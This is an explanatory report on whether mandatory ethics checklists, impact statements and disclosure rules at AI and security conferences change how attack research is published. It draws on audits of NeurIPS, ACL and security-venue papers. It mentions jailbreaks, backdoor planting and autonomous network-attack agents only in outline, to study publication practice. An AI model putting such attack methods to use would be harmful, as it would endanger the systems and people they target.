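# Do mandatory ethics and impact statements change how AI attack research is published?

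## What do conferences require, and what would count as a change?

Attack research shows how to make an AI system fail or misbehave, or how to use AI to attack other systems. Much of it appears at academic conferences, which serve computer science as journals serve other fields. Machine learning researchers send it to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general conferences in their field, or to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) when it concerns language. The four leading conferences for security researchers are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS.

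Since 2020, machine learning and security conferences have asked authors to discuss the harm their work could do. NeurIPS introduced a compulsory broader impact statement that year. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces the security field's recent interest in ethics to controversies such as the Encore paper, whose measurements of web censorship raised fears for users living under repressive governments, and the "hypocrite commits" affair, in which University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel without asking its developers. IEEE S&P accepted the Minnesota paper, which the researchers later withdrew, and leading security venues responded by setting up ethics committees. Both projects put people at risk while the research was under way, whereas the larger worry with attack research is usually harm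 after publication. Rules developed in response to the first problem now have to address the second as well.

The worry arises because attack research is dual use, meaning that the same result or tool can serve both defenders and people who mean harm. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) studies one example, language-model agents that break into computer networks on their own. A company can use such an agent to find weak spots in its own network before a criminal does, but anyone who obtains the agent can also use it against a hospital that never agreed to a test. Happe and Cito add that the potential for harm grows automatically as the underlying models improve, so authors who assess the risk at publication may be assessing a weaker tool than the one people will be running a year later. Another large branch of attack research studies safeguard bypasses, also called jailbreaks,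 which get a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The developer can use a paper on a bypass to fix the model, but until then other readers can use the paper to get around the safeguard.

### How a paper reaches the public

A conference controls only part of the publication process. Authors often post a preprint, a complete version of the paper on a public server, before any reviewer has read it. They submit the paper to a conference, where reviewers judge it without knowing who wrote it and the programme chairs, who run the selection, make the final decision. The conference publishes accepted papers in its proceedings. Authors often put the artefacts, meaning the code, data, prompts or models that accompany a paper, in a public repository at a time they choose, although some venues now require authors to share them for a paper to be accepted.

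A paper can be public well before a conference's ethics review begins. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the submission deadline at 6 May and the announcement of decisions at 24 September. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the main ethics review period for 6 to 20 July. A paper posted as a preprint on deadline day was therefore public for two months before the main ethics review began and for twenty weeks before decisions were announced.

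NeurIPS, USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS all allow preprints. NeurIPS says in its handbook for authors and reviewers (2026) that it will not reject a paper because a preprint exists, since authors should be able to put a public date on their work and share it promptly. USENIX's call for papers for its 2026 symposium, which sets out the conference's rules for the year, lets authors post preprints, give talks and disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during review. IEEE S&P (*IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*) lets authors post a preprint but says they should not advertise it widely. NDSS neither encourages nor forbids preprints. The limits on publicity mostly protect anonymous review and do little to delay the spread of an attack.

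The gap matters most for coordinated disclosure, which many papers call responsible disclosure. Researchers report a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publish after a fix or an agreed date. The period between the report and publication is the embargo. IEEE S&P took papers for the second round of its 2026 symposium until 13 November 2025, and required authors to disclose vulnerabilities by the rebuttal deadline in mid-February 2026. It strongly recommended earlier disclosure and expected researchers to avoid "gratuitous harm". But the only fixed date for disclosure fell three months after submission, and authors could post a preprint at any point in between. USENIX was stricter and expected disclosure before submission, unless authors made a convincing case for waiting. It also let authors ask for an accepted paper to be held back until the symposium opened on 12 August 2026. That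 could give a vendor almost seven more months to prepare a fix for a flaw described in a first-round paper, since final files for that round were due on 15 January.

After a rejection, the preprint stays online, and the authors can try another conference. NeurIPS even lets authors make rejected papers public on its review site, marked as rejected. The penalty is losing a place in the conference's proceedings. Academic careers depend heavily on such places, so this matters to most authors, but it does little to deter a group content to publish online. Such groups are not rare in this field. Happe and Cito found that the usual bibliographic database missed much of the literature on attacking agents because so many papers exist only as preprints. A second search to catch these supplied 19 of their 54 papers.

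### Four instruments

Conferences have four instruments for influencing authors, and each relies on a different step between the rule and the conduct.

An impact statement is a passage in a paper on the possible social effects of the work. Requiring one is meant to make authors think about misuse they would otherwise overlook. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) offers some support for this premise, suggesting that ethical discussion in security papers often falls short, perhaps because authors are unaware of what their work implies. If so, a requirement should help, but it will do little more than add a paragraph if authors already know the risks and publish because their field rewards publication. NeurIPS no longer requires the passage. Its 2026 handbook tells authors that they don't need a section titled "broader impacts", though they should still consider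 harmful effects and may discuss them anywhere in the paper.

NeurIPS does require an ethics checklist, a fixed set of questions about responsible conduct that authors answer when they submit. Under its guidelines, papers that omit the checklist face desk rejection, meaning rejection without review. The checklist encourages reflection, and its answers are also published with the paper, so readers can compare them with what the authors did. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This leniency makes honest answers more likely, but it also means that an author can admit to a risk and do nothing about it without being penalized for the answer. USENIX had a similar but shorter requirement in 2026. When registering a paper, authors had to attest that they had considered the ethics of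 the research and that their plans for after publication were also ethical.

An ethics section is a titled part of a paper that explains the ethical decisions made in doing and publishing the research. Through its guidance, a venue can tell authors what the section must contain and therefore what they must think through. USENIX gave the fullest guidance in its 2026 call for papers. Authors had to identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, the research team and society at large, and describe how the research and its publication might affect each of them. They had to list the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it. USENIX referred authors to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical guidelines for computer and information security research, for principles. Its principles are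 to do good and avoid harm, respect persons, act justly, and respect the law and the public interest.

USENIX also told authors not to choose a decision first and then look for an argument to support it, and not to justify a procedure by pointing out that an earlier paper had used it. Approval from an institutional review board, the university body that vets research on human subjects, was not enough either, because such boards are not expected to understand security research well.

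Ethics review is extra scrutiny of a submitted paper on ethical grounds, separate from the assessment of its scientific merit. It has force because it can lead to rejection. At NeurIPS, reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can flag a paper for possible breaches of the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then write comments, which the authors can answer. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. IEEE S&P has a research ethics committee that examines papers flagged by reviewers and advises the programme chairs. NDSS has an equivalent called the Ethics Review Board. In all three systems, specialists examine a paper only after someone flags it, so they may never see a paper whose dangers no reviewer notices.

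### The rules in 2026

Two sets of rules applied during 2026 because security conferences take papers many months ahead. The calls for the 2026 meetings covered papers submitted in 2025 and early 2026, and the calls for 2027 took over during the year. The table therefore includes both the older and newer calls from USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS, along with ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026.

| Venue and edition | Compulsory for every paper | Conditional or encouraged | Can chairs reject a paper over it? |
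|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Ethics checklist | Discussion of social harms, anywhere in the paper; disclosure through the system owner's procedure if the paper exposes a vulnerability; safeguards on release for models with a high risk of misuse | Yes: without review if the checklist is missing; on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Appendix titled "Ethical Considerations", up to one page | Disclosure of vulnerabilities before submission, or a convincing argument for delay | Yes: without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate; also for failure to disclose |
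| USENIX Security 2027 (papers due from August 2026) | No ethics text | Ethics appendix "strongly encouraged"; chairs may ask for more information | Yes, on ethical grounds |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Section titled "Ethics considerations"; "None" is a valid entry | Disclosure of vulnerabilities by the rebuttal deadline | Yes: on ethical grounds, with advice from the research ethics committee; lack of disclosure can also count against a paper |
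| IEEE S&P 2027 | Ethics field on the submission form; ethics section in the final version | Discussion of harmful uses if the paper presents a new attack or tool; disclosure as in 2026 | Yes, as in 2026 |
| ACM CCS 2026 | No ethics text | "Ethical Considerations" appendix, compulsory if the paper raises potential ethical concerns | Yes: without review if a paper that needs the appendix lacks it |
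| NDSS 2026 and NDSS 2027 | No ethics text | Optional ethics section; disclosure, or at least a plan for it, if the paper reports a potentially high-impact vulnerability | Yes: regardless of scientific merit, if authors fail to address ethical concerns |
| ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences, 2026 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

All six security venues whose 2026 rules Happe and Cito compared can reject papers on ethical grounds, including two smaller ones that give authors only a sentence or two on what they expect. The venues differ in what authors have to write, and USENIX has changed its requirements every year. Its 2025 guidelines required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but not to follow the document precisely. For 2026, USENIX expected the full analysis or a justified alternative, and warned that even giving the appendix the wrong name could lead to desk rejection. USENIX's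 *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), in a revision dated 7 July, then listed the end of the compulsory appendix first among its changes. The organisers now expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and they want authors and reviewers to focus their effort on work with new or substantial risks.

IEEE S&P, by contrast, added a passage on the misuse of new attacks to its 2027 call. The 2026 call had dealt with disclosure and human subjects. Authors who develop new tools, including "new modes of attack", should now discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. The compulsory text has moved from the submitted paper to the submission form, but accepted papers must still include it. For attack research, the 2027 rule is arguably more demanding than the 2026 one, since "None" is hard to defend when the paper's contribution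 is an attack.

Under a conditional rule, the author first decides whether it applies. ACM CCS gives "real-world vulnerability analysis" as an example of work that needs the appendix and advises authors in doubt to include one. Someone who has attacked an openly available model on a laboratory machine could reasonably read that example either way. The disclosure rules raise a similar doubt about safeguard bypasses. They use the word "vulnerabilities", which comes from software security, where a flaw usually has an owner who can fix it. IEEE S&P's wording covers any kind of vulnerability in a deployed system, which is broad enough to include a bypass, and Happe and Cito treat reporting bypasses as part of the same duty. But none of the disclosure clauses in these calls mentions bypasses by name, and an author who regards a bypass as a finding about model behaviour could conclude that there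 is nobody to notify.

### Five outcomes

To ask whether such rules change how researchers publish attacks is to ask several questions at once, because a paper can respond to a known danger in very different ways. From weakest to strongest:

1. The authors mention that someone could use the work for harm.
2. They offer a countermeasure that defenders can use.
3. They withhold artefacts or restrict access to them.
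4. They warn the developer of the affected system before they publish.
5. They redesign the project, or drop it.

The outcomes are ordered by how far authors depart from publishing everything, not by how much harm they prevent. Withholding code may slow defenders more than criminals, and a warning achieves little if the developer ignores it. Authors also don't have to move through the outcomes in order, since a team can warn a developer and then release all its code.

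Mentions of harm are the weakest evidence of changed conduct because they are the easiest outcome for a rule to produce. A conference can get them by rejecting papers that lack a paragraph on harm. Offering a countermeasure takes more effort, and only advice to defenders counts as one here. Researchers who test an attacking agent usually confine it to an isolated network, but Happe and Cito code such precautions separately because isolation protects the experiment, not the people whom a released agent might later hit. Even the strict USENIX rule of 2026 did not make countermeasures compulsory. Authors had to report the harms they had left unmitigated, so they could comply by admitting those harms without offering a countermeasure.

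Authors can restrict artefacts to different degrees. They can withhold the code, give only approved people access to code, data or a model (gated access), or publish a model, tool or method in steps, with time between steps to watch for misuse and prepare defences (staged release). Other conference rules discourage all of these restrictions. USENIX and ACM CCS require authors to share their artefacts or explain why they cannot, though both accept the danger of premature release as an explanation. A warning to the developer is easier to check than most other responses if the authors report it, because it has a recipient and a date. It is also the only step for which IEEE S&P and USENIX set a deadline.

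Counting papers with any of these four outcomes doesn't by itself show that the rules caused a change, because authors warned vendors and withheld code long before conferences told them to. The effect of a rule is the difference between what authors did under it and what the same authors would have done without it. Estimating that difference requires papers from before the rule or from comparable venues that lack it.

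Redesign and abandonment are even harder to detect from published papers. An abandoned project leaves no paper, and a redesigned one leaves a paper about the safer study, so readers learn of the riskier plan only if the authors choose to mention it. USENIX asks researchers and reviewers to accept that some studies should not be done and that some finished ones should not be published. Yet every ethics section in its proceedings comes from a team that decided to carry out its study and publish it. Happe and Cito ran into this problem when they looked for explicit decisions to publish. Most papers contained none, so they had to treat publication itself as the decision.

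An audit of published papers can mislead in either direction because it misses projects that were abandoned or published elsewhere. If a rule persuades a few teams to abandon their most dangerous projects and changes nothing else, auditors would find the same habits as before and might conclude that the rule had failed. If authors who dislike the rule instead take their papers elsewhere, the conference's proceedings would look more careful, even though the attacks still reached the public through another venue or a preprint server. Telling these cases apart would require interviews with researchers, ethics committee records, or a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew which would lead to a paper.

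## What did authors write when NeurIPS required impact statements?

The NeurIPS requirement lasted for one conference. The 2020 programme chairs introduced it, and their successors replaced it with a checklist in March 2021. But nearly every paper accepted in 2020 had a broader impact passage in the same place under the same heading, so researchers could collect the full set and count what authors had written. One group studied the statements in papers on attacking and defending machine learning systems.

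### Where the requirement came from

The idea for the requirement came from *It's Time to Do Something*, a March 2018 blog post by Hecht, Wilcox and ten colleagues, which they archived as a paper in 2021. They wrote it after discussions at the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the ACM, one of computing's main professional societies. They complained that computing papers advertised benefits to society and almost never mentioned harms, as if medical researchers reported what a treatment cured and left out its side effects.

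Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers use their existing power to insist that a paper consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and that they expect evidence for those impacts, such as citations to earlier research or reputable news outlets. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test suits the harms they discussed most, such as job losses from automation, low pay for crowdworkers and the energy consumption of blockchains. Those harms arise from ordinary use, and journalists had already written about them. The test suits attack research less well, because journalists can't have covered a new attack before it is published.

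If a paper seemed likely to do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues wanted its authors to describe technology or policy that could offset the harm. If the authors could find none, the conference should publish the paper anyway. But they thought a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get a job, tenure or a promotion. In Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, Hecht said that people who must repeatedly present work with openly stated harms will start to make different decisions. On this theory, a statement matters mostly for its effect on the author's next project, which is hard to detect by auditing published papers.

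In early 2020, NeurIPS began requiring papers to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, and the statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. The organisers also wanted authors to think about "potential nefarious uses", according to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Misuse was thus part of the purpose from the start, although the call for papers did not use the word.

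NeurIPS put much less pressure on authors than Hecht and colleagues had proposed. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said that reviewers would check whether a paper addressed its broader impact adequately, but that the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. If work was very theoretical or general, its authors could write that a discussion was not applicable. Hecht and colleagues had predicted that some authors would resort to boilerplate, and NeurIPS itself supplied some. For theoretical papers, it offered the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, it offered a template with gaps for a positive impact, a negative impact and the results of a system failure.

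A separate, stronger rule in the same call allowed NeurIPS to reject work on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, and gave as one example methods with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Few attack papers fit that description, because their authors almost always present the attack as a way of finding weaknesses. Reviewers could flag a paper, but the chairs passed it to ethics advisers only if it also had strong technical reviews. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions that year (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, 2021), so the advisers saw roughly one paper in 700.

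### What the statements contained

Most authors wrote a short paragraph. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings and found a median length of 138 words and a mean of 169. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. That paper had contributors whose main job was to analyse such questions. Most research teams have nobody in that role, so the GPT-3 statement is better evidence of what the format allowed than of what the rule could get from an ordinary author.

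Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to find authors who had declined the task. They classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opting out. That total includes 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, so the share could range from 7% to 11% depending on how strictly those are read.

The responses varied widely by subject. Authors opted out of writing a statement for a quarter of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, but for only 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Perhaps more strikingly, three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. Length followed the same pattern, from an average of 117 words in theory to 211 in social aspects. Among applied papers, statements averaged 223 words for those on language,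 even excluding the GPT-3 paper, and 166 for those on computer vision, which includes facial recognition.

Affiliation mattered less. Eleven per cent of papers by academics alone opted out, compared with 9% of papers with both academic and industry authors and 7% of those by industry authors alone, although the last figure rests on only eight papers. These rates are weak evidence about whether companies discourage their staff from admitting harm, because an employee under that pressure could write a full-length statement and leave out any harms the company would not want admitted.

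Ashurst and colleagues measured only indirectly how many authors named harms. They counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found at least one positive term in 90% of statements and at least one negative term in 80%. Words for strengths appeared in 60%, and words for limitations in 37%. They call the method a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals claims a benefit without using any of the positive words, and many harms can be described the same way. Their list of frequent words is more informative about misuse. "Malicious" appeared 113 times across all statements, so at most 6% of them contained it. Authors can describe misuse in other terms, but "privacy" appeared 403 times and "fairness" 243 times, which suggests that deliberate misuse was a less familiar concern than those the field was already debating.

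*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2021) groups the contents of a sample of 300 statements by theme, recording which areas of life authors mentioned, how specific and how certain they were, and what remedies they recommended. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in 10% each, and labour in 6%. These percentages count mentions of a topic, whether as a benefit or a risk, so the figure for robustness and reliability can include statements that promise a more reliable system as well as those that warn of failures.

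Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that authors differed in their willingness to discuss harm. Some added a caveat about misuse, while others mentioned the downside briefly, omitted it or declared that there was none. Some wrote only about the effect on their own technical field, although the organisers had asked about society. Nanayakkara and colleagues also point out that the rule did not require authors to talk to anyone who might be harmed. For an attack paper, the developer of the affected system would be an obvious person to consult, but the 2020 call did not mention contacting developers.

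A small survey helps explain why so many authors wrote so little. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports 50 responses to an online questionnaire, about three quarters of them from researchers who had submitted to the conference. The great majority of those researchers had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from outside the team. More than 75% believed that the statements had not affected the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made them reflect on their work. People with strong feelings about the rule may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are rough. Still, the belief that statements didn't count was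 close to what NeurIPS had told authors, so spending less than two hours on one seems reasonable.

### Adversarial machine learning

*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined NeurIPS 2020 papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of how an opponent can make a model fail and how to prevent it. The researchers searched paper titles for fragments such as "adversar", "robust", "poison" and "attack", found 154 papers, and kept 91 after checking each one by hand. They excluded papers on attacks that reveal private training data. All four researchers coded the 16 papers that NeurIPS had given a special distinction. Two of the four, assigned at random, coded each of the remaining 75, and the group settled disagreements by discussion.

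Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. The other three had a comment that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society.

| What Albert and colleagues looked for | Number of the 88 statements |
|---|---|
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Names at least one negative impact | 45 |
| Names a security risk | 23 |
| Names a harm to society other than a security risk | 13 |
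| Refers to harms of the broader field | 13 |
| Names an environmental harm | 5 |
| Discusses limitations of the work | 22 |
| Gives a specific example of how people might use the work | 36 |
| Cites other work | 28 |
| Discusses the ethics of doing the research | 5 |
| Assumes that robustness is always good | 62 |
| Assumes that attackers are bad and defenders good | 38 |

Two thirds of the statements mainly repeated what the paper had already said. Only 30 went beyond that, yet 45 named a negative impact, so at least 15 named a harm while mainly restating the paper. Counting mentions of harm as a sign of reflection could therefore overstate how many statements were reflective.

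The most common security risk in the statements was that adversaries would use a published attack to cause harm (the dual-use problem). Only 23 of the 88 statements named it, which may partly reflect the sample, since it contains much more defence and theory than attack. Judging by their titles, only about a fifth of the 91 papers present a new attack, and a few have little to do with security. Albert and colleagues do not give separate figures for the attack papers, so the total is compatible with nearly all of them naming misuse or hardly any.

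Only five statements discussed the ethics of doing the research, which is harder to excuse because the call had explicitly asked about ethical aspects. Albert and colleagues were surprised by the number, noting that much of this research uses a lot of computing power and some of it involves human subjects. Publishing also involves ethical decisions, such as whether to release working code and whom to tell first. The coding form had no question about those decisions or about countermeasures, so the audit can show whether authors mentioned a danger but not whether they did anything about it.

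Albert and colleagues mainly studied the values behind the statements, and two assumptions stood out. The first, which they call "robustness as a final value", is that machine learning systems ought to resist attack whatever their purpose. Sixty-two statements relied on it, 11 did not, and the coders could not tell in the remaining 15. Authors who gave examples tended to choose self-driving cars and health care, where almost everyone would want a system to withstand interference. The assumption is harder to accept when a protester is trying to defeat a government's facial recognition network. One exception, a paper on defending groups of models, acknowledged that no technique for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications.

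The other assumption is that attackers are bad and defenders are good. Thirty-eight statements relied on it, often by describing anyone who would use an attack as "malicious" or "malevolent". Only eight rejected it, and 42 gave too little information to tell. This division does not fit groups such as armed forces, which attack systems as well as defend them. Military bodies had helped to fund 32 of the 91 papers, but authors generally did not discuss how their funding might affect the impact of their work.

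Together, these assumptions can make an attack paper look harmless to the people who wrote it. Suppose a researcher discovers how to make a widely used kind of model fail. If robustness is always good, the paper contributes to safety, because exposing the failure is a step towards fixing it. If attackers are bad and defenders good, the researcher is a defender, because the purpose of publishing is to improve the system, and any harm that follows is the fault of malicious strangers. The researcher can sincerely believe this and even mention those strangers in the paper. But this reasoning leaves out the period after publication when attackers have the method and defenders have no fix, and the possibility that a fix never comes. Someone who reasons this way has little cause to delay the code or write to the developer first, since publishing already seems protective.

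Albert and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same assumptions. They worried that the field was too suspicious of attacks and so overlooked those that could help people resist surveillance or test a system for bias. A researcher persuaded by them might publish more attacks. The two concerns are still compatible, because both are objections to judging work by whether its author is attacking or defending a system. Whether an attack does harm depends on which system it affects, who can use it and who can repair the damage.

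The statements may also reflect what is customary in the field more than what authors believe. Albert and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the statements accurately describing authors' values. A researcher with an hour to spare, writing for reviewers in the same field, might well repeat the field's standard justification without having thought much about it. That would be hardly more encouraging for efforts to change how attacks are published.

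### The dispute over foresight and box-ticking

Prunkl and colleagues gave reasons not to expect much from the requirement, although they did not oppose it and proposed ways to improve it. Their main concern was that impacts are hard to predict. Machine learning methods are general, so a researcher who develops a new technique may not know which products will eventually use it, let alone how those products will affect society. Even social scientists who specialise in such forecasts find them hard, and computer scientists rarely have any training in them.

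In an earlier British experiment, Owen and Goldberg studied nanoscience researchers who had to list the risks of their projects when applying for a grant. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt unqualified for the task. Those who engaged more fully had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The comparison is discouraging for NeurIPS because the nanoscientists answered before their research began, when they could still have changed it, whereas NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after finishing the work.

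The other worry was that authors would treat the statement as a box to tick. Deadlines are tight, and writing a statement takes time from the part of the paper that determines acceptance. Authors may also prefer to discuss small risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's. Prunkl and colleagues feared that such statements could do harm by giving readers a false sense of security or leading researchers to treat ethics as something to add at the end.

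Hecht and colleagues had already answered some of these objections. They argued that authors make uncertain predictions about society when they claim their work will be useful, so uncertainty can't be a reason to predict only the good effects. They also argued that many harms are foreseeable. For example, it was obvious for years that self-driving vehicles could disrupt employment. They discouraged boilerplate but thought it would still improve on papers that "almost never consider negative impacts at all".

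Prunkl and colleagues also thought the statements might help technical researchers, who know the limits of their own methods better than anyone, spot dangers early enough for others to prepare. Repeated practice could, in time, produce a generation of researchers used to thinking about consequences and willing to change direction because of them. The statements would also form a public record of which risks researchers agreed on and which they disputed. Jack Poulson, founder of the industry watchdog Tech Inquiry, made a more modest claim. He said in a news report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society in December 2020, that there was a lot of value "even in getting people to think about these things".

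The objection that authors can't foresee harmful uses is weaker for attack papers than for most machine learning papers, because an attack paper already demonstrates a harmful use, while the inventor of a faster training method may be unable to name one. An attack author who never mentions misuse therefore can't plausibly blame the difficulty of prediction. It is still difficult to judge how likely misuse is, how much damage it would do and how quickly defenders could respond, and a useful statement would discuss those things.

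The counts support the critics' view that the statements were box-ticking. The median statement was 138 words long, two thirds of those in adversarial machine learning mainly restated the paper, and nearly half of those named no harm. Few authors in that field discussed the ethics of their own research, even though the call for papers had told them to. The survey also suggests that authors put in little effort, since people don't usually spend long on an answer they think nobody will use.

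The defenders can fairly point to the 45 adversarial machine learning statements that did name a harm. If Hecht and colleagues were right that such discussion had been almost absent before, the requirement probably produced much of it. But nobody coded a matching sample of 2019 papers to check this, and naming a harm is the response that requires the least of authors. The requirement also created the promised public record, without which none of these audits would exist. That record shows what authors were prepared to write in public, but not what they had considered or done.

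We can't tell from the counts whether authors would have become better at writing the statements with practice. Authors in 2020 had little official guidance and few examples to copy, and 92% of respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said that examples would have helped. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year was too short to judge what the requirement could achieve. Michael Littman, speaking for the organisers in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, had expected norms for the statements to develop over "the next several conferences", but the requirement lasted for only one.

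### Replacement by a checklist

The 2021 programme chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, announced the change to a checklist on 26 March 2021. After reviewing feedback from authors, discussion at a workshop on broader impacts and the practices of other conferences, they concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The checklist covered social harm alongside other matters, such as reproducibility, and the chairs put it in the paper template so that authors would see the questions while writing. Ethics review continued separately.

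The chairs presented the checklist as a way of building on the statements, and in one respect it was, because authors could now discuss harm wherever it fitted the argument instead of in a separate section after the main text. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra space, but Ashurst and colleagues observed that authors could still fill it with another experiment. The question became "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?", and authors could answer "no" without risking rejection. The change also made later audits harder, because researchers could no longer find the relevant passage by its heading.

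NeurIPS has since revised the wording. The checklist reproduced in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) covers both positive and negative impacts. Under its guidance, authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. The guidance also includes ways to reduce harm, such as gated release of models and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS asked authors to discuss bad outcomes but did not suggest ways to prevent them.

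## Do authors of attack papers act on the risks they name?

The audits of NeurIPS statements recorded what authors wrote, but not whether they withheld code or warned anyone. Two later audits looked at both. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) covered 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. Happe and Cito read 54 papers on agents that break into computer networks. Neither group interviewed authors, so they could find only actions that left a trace in a paper or its code repository, and would have missed an unreported email warning a developer.

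### Papers on language technology

Lent and colleagues took their papers from the proceedings of the ACL conferences between 2019 and 2024. They covered three kinds of attack: altering a text so that a model misreads it, planting hidden behaviour in a model during training, and recovering private text from the numbers a model uses to represent it. They coded 50 of the papers as presenting an attack, sometimes with a defence, and 30 as presenting only a defence. They looked for an ethics section first, then read the introduction, conclusion and limitations, and finally searched the full text for related keywords before recording a topic as missing.

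Even after that search, they found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. Thirty papers (37%) mentioned misuse, and none declared coordinated disclosure. Twenty-nine (36%) had no usable public code, including five whose link was broken or led to an empty repository.

Albert and colleagues gave no separate figures for attack papers at NeurIPS, but the appendix to this audit shows how each paper was coded. Twenty-three of the 50 papers that present an attack on a language model mention possible misuse, compared with seven of the 30 that offer only a defence. Lent and colleagues cite papers whose authors described their defences as unlikely to be misused, impossible to misuse or even morally noble, although one team warned that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it.

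The complete absence of coordinated disclosure does not necessarily mean that researchers ignored the risks they named. Most of the papers concern models that anyone can download, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Meta released years ago. Google could be warned about a flaw in BERT, but it has no control over the copies already running on other people's machines. Other papers concern small models that researchers trained for the experiment, so there was no outside developer to warn. A weakness may also come from the way a model learned, and fixing it could then require expensive retraining instead of a few lines of code. A researcher who tests one attack on a dozen models would have to contact a dozen developers, all of whom might reply that they can do nothing.

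Lent and colleagues still want authors to try to disclose attacks on these old models, because people use them heavily and both companies still offer official versions. They suggest writing to the model's creators or opening an issue on the platform that hosts it, though an issue that anyone can read is closer to publication than to a private warning. Some of the 80 papers tested commercial systems, including OpenAI's, and also reported no disclosure, so the age of the models can't excuse every case. The search terms did not include safeguard bypasses, so the audit provides the least evidence about these attacks. A warning would be most useful for them, because a company often runs the affected model and could change it.

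### Before and after the ACL checklist

The same appendix allows a rough test of a compulsory ethics checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the ACL conferences, at first only encouraged authors to complete a checklist, but required one from its December 2021 deadline (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). The checklist asks whether authors discussed the potential risks of their work. ACL Rolling Review's current guidance gives adversarial attacks as an example of a security risk and suggests much the same remedies as NeurIPS. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why.

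| Year of publication | Papers | Discuss ethics | Name misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 19 | 12 | 11 |
| 2022 | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| 2023 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| 2024 | 20 | 11 | 9 |

Authors discussed ethics in 12 of the 25 papers from 2019 to 2021 (48%) and in 27 of the 55 from 2022 to 2024 (49%). The share of papers that named misuse fell from 44% to 35%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. There is no sign in these figures that the compulsory checklist led more authors to discuss ethics or misuse in the paper itself.

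However, the yearly counts suggest an earlier change. None of the six papers from 2019 and 2020 discussed ethics, but 12 of the 19 from 2021 did. The ACL 2021 organisers asked in their *Ethics FAQ* for an explicit discussion wherever a paper might raise ethical issues, and reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. The association's North American conference also ran an ethics review that year, described in *NAACL Ethics Review Process Report-Back*. These policies may have caused the rise and left little for the checklist to change. But six papers are a small baseline, and interest in ethics was growing across the field, so authors might have written more about it anyway.

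The comparison is also imprecise because a paper submitted in November 2021 did not have to complete the checklist but came out in 2022. And authors could describe risks on the checklist, which readers did not always see. ACL 2023 printed completed checklists with its papers, but the ACL conferences made this a standing requirement only after the last paper in the audit, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

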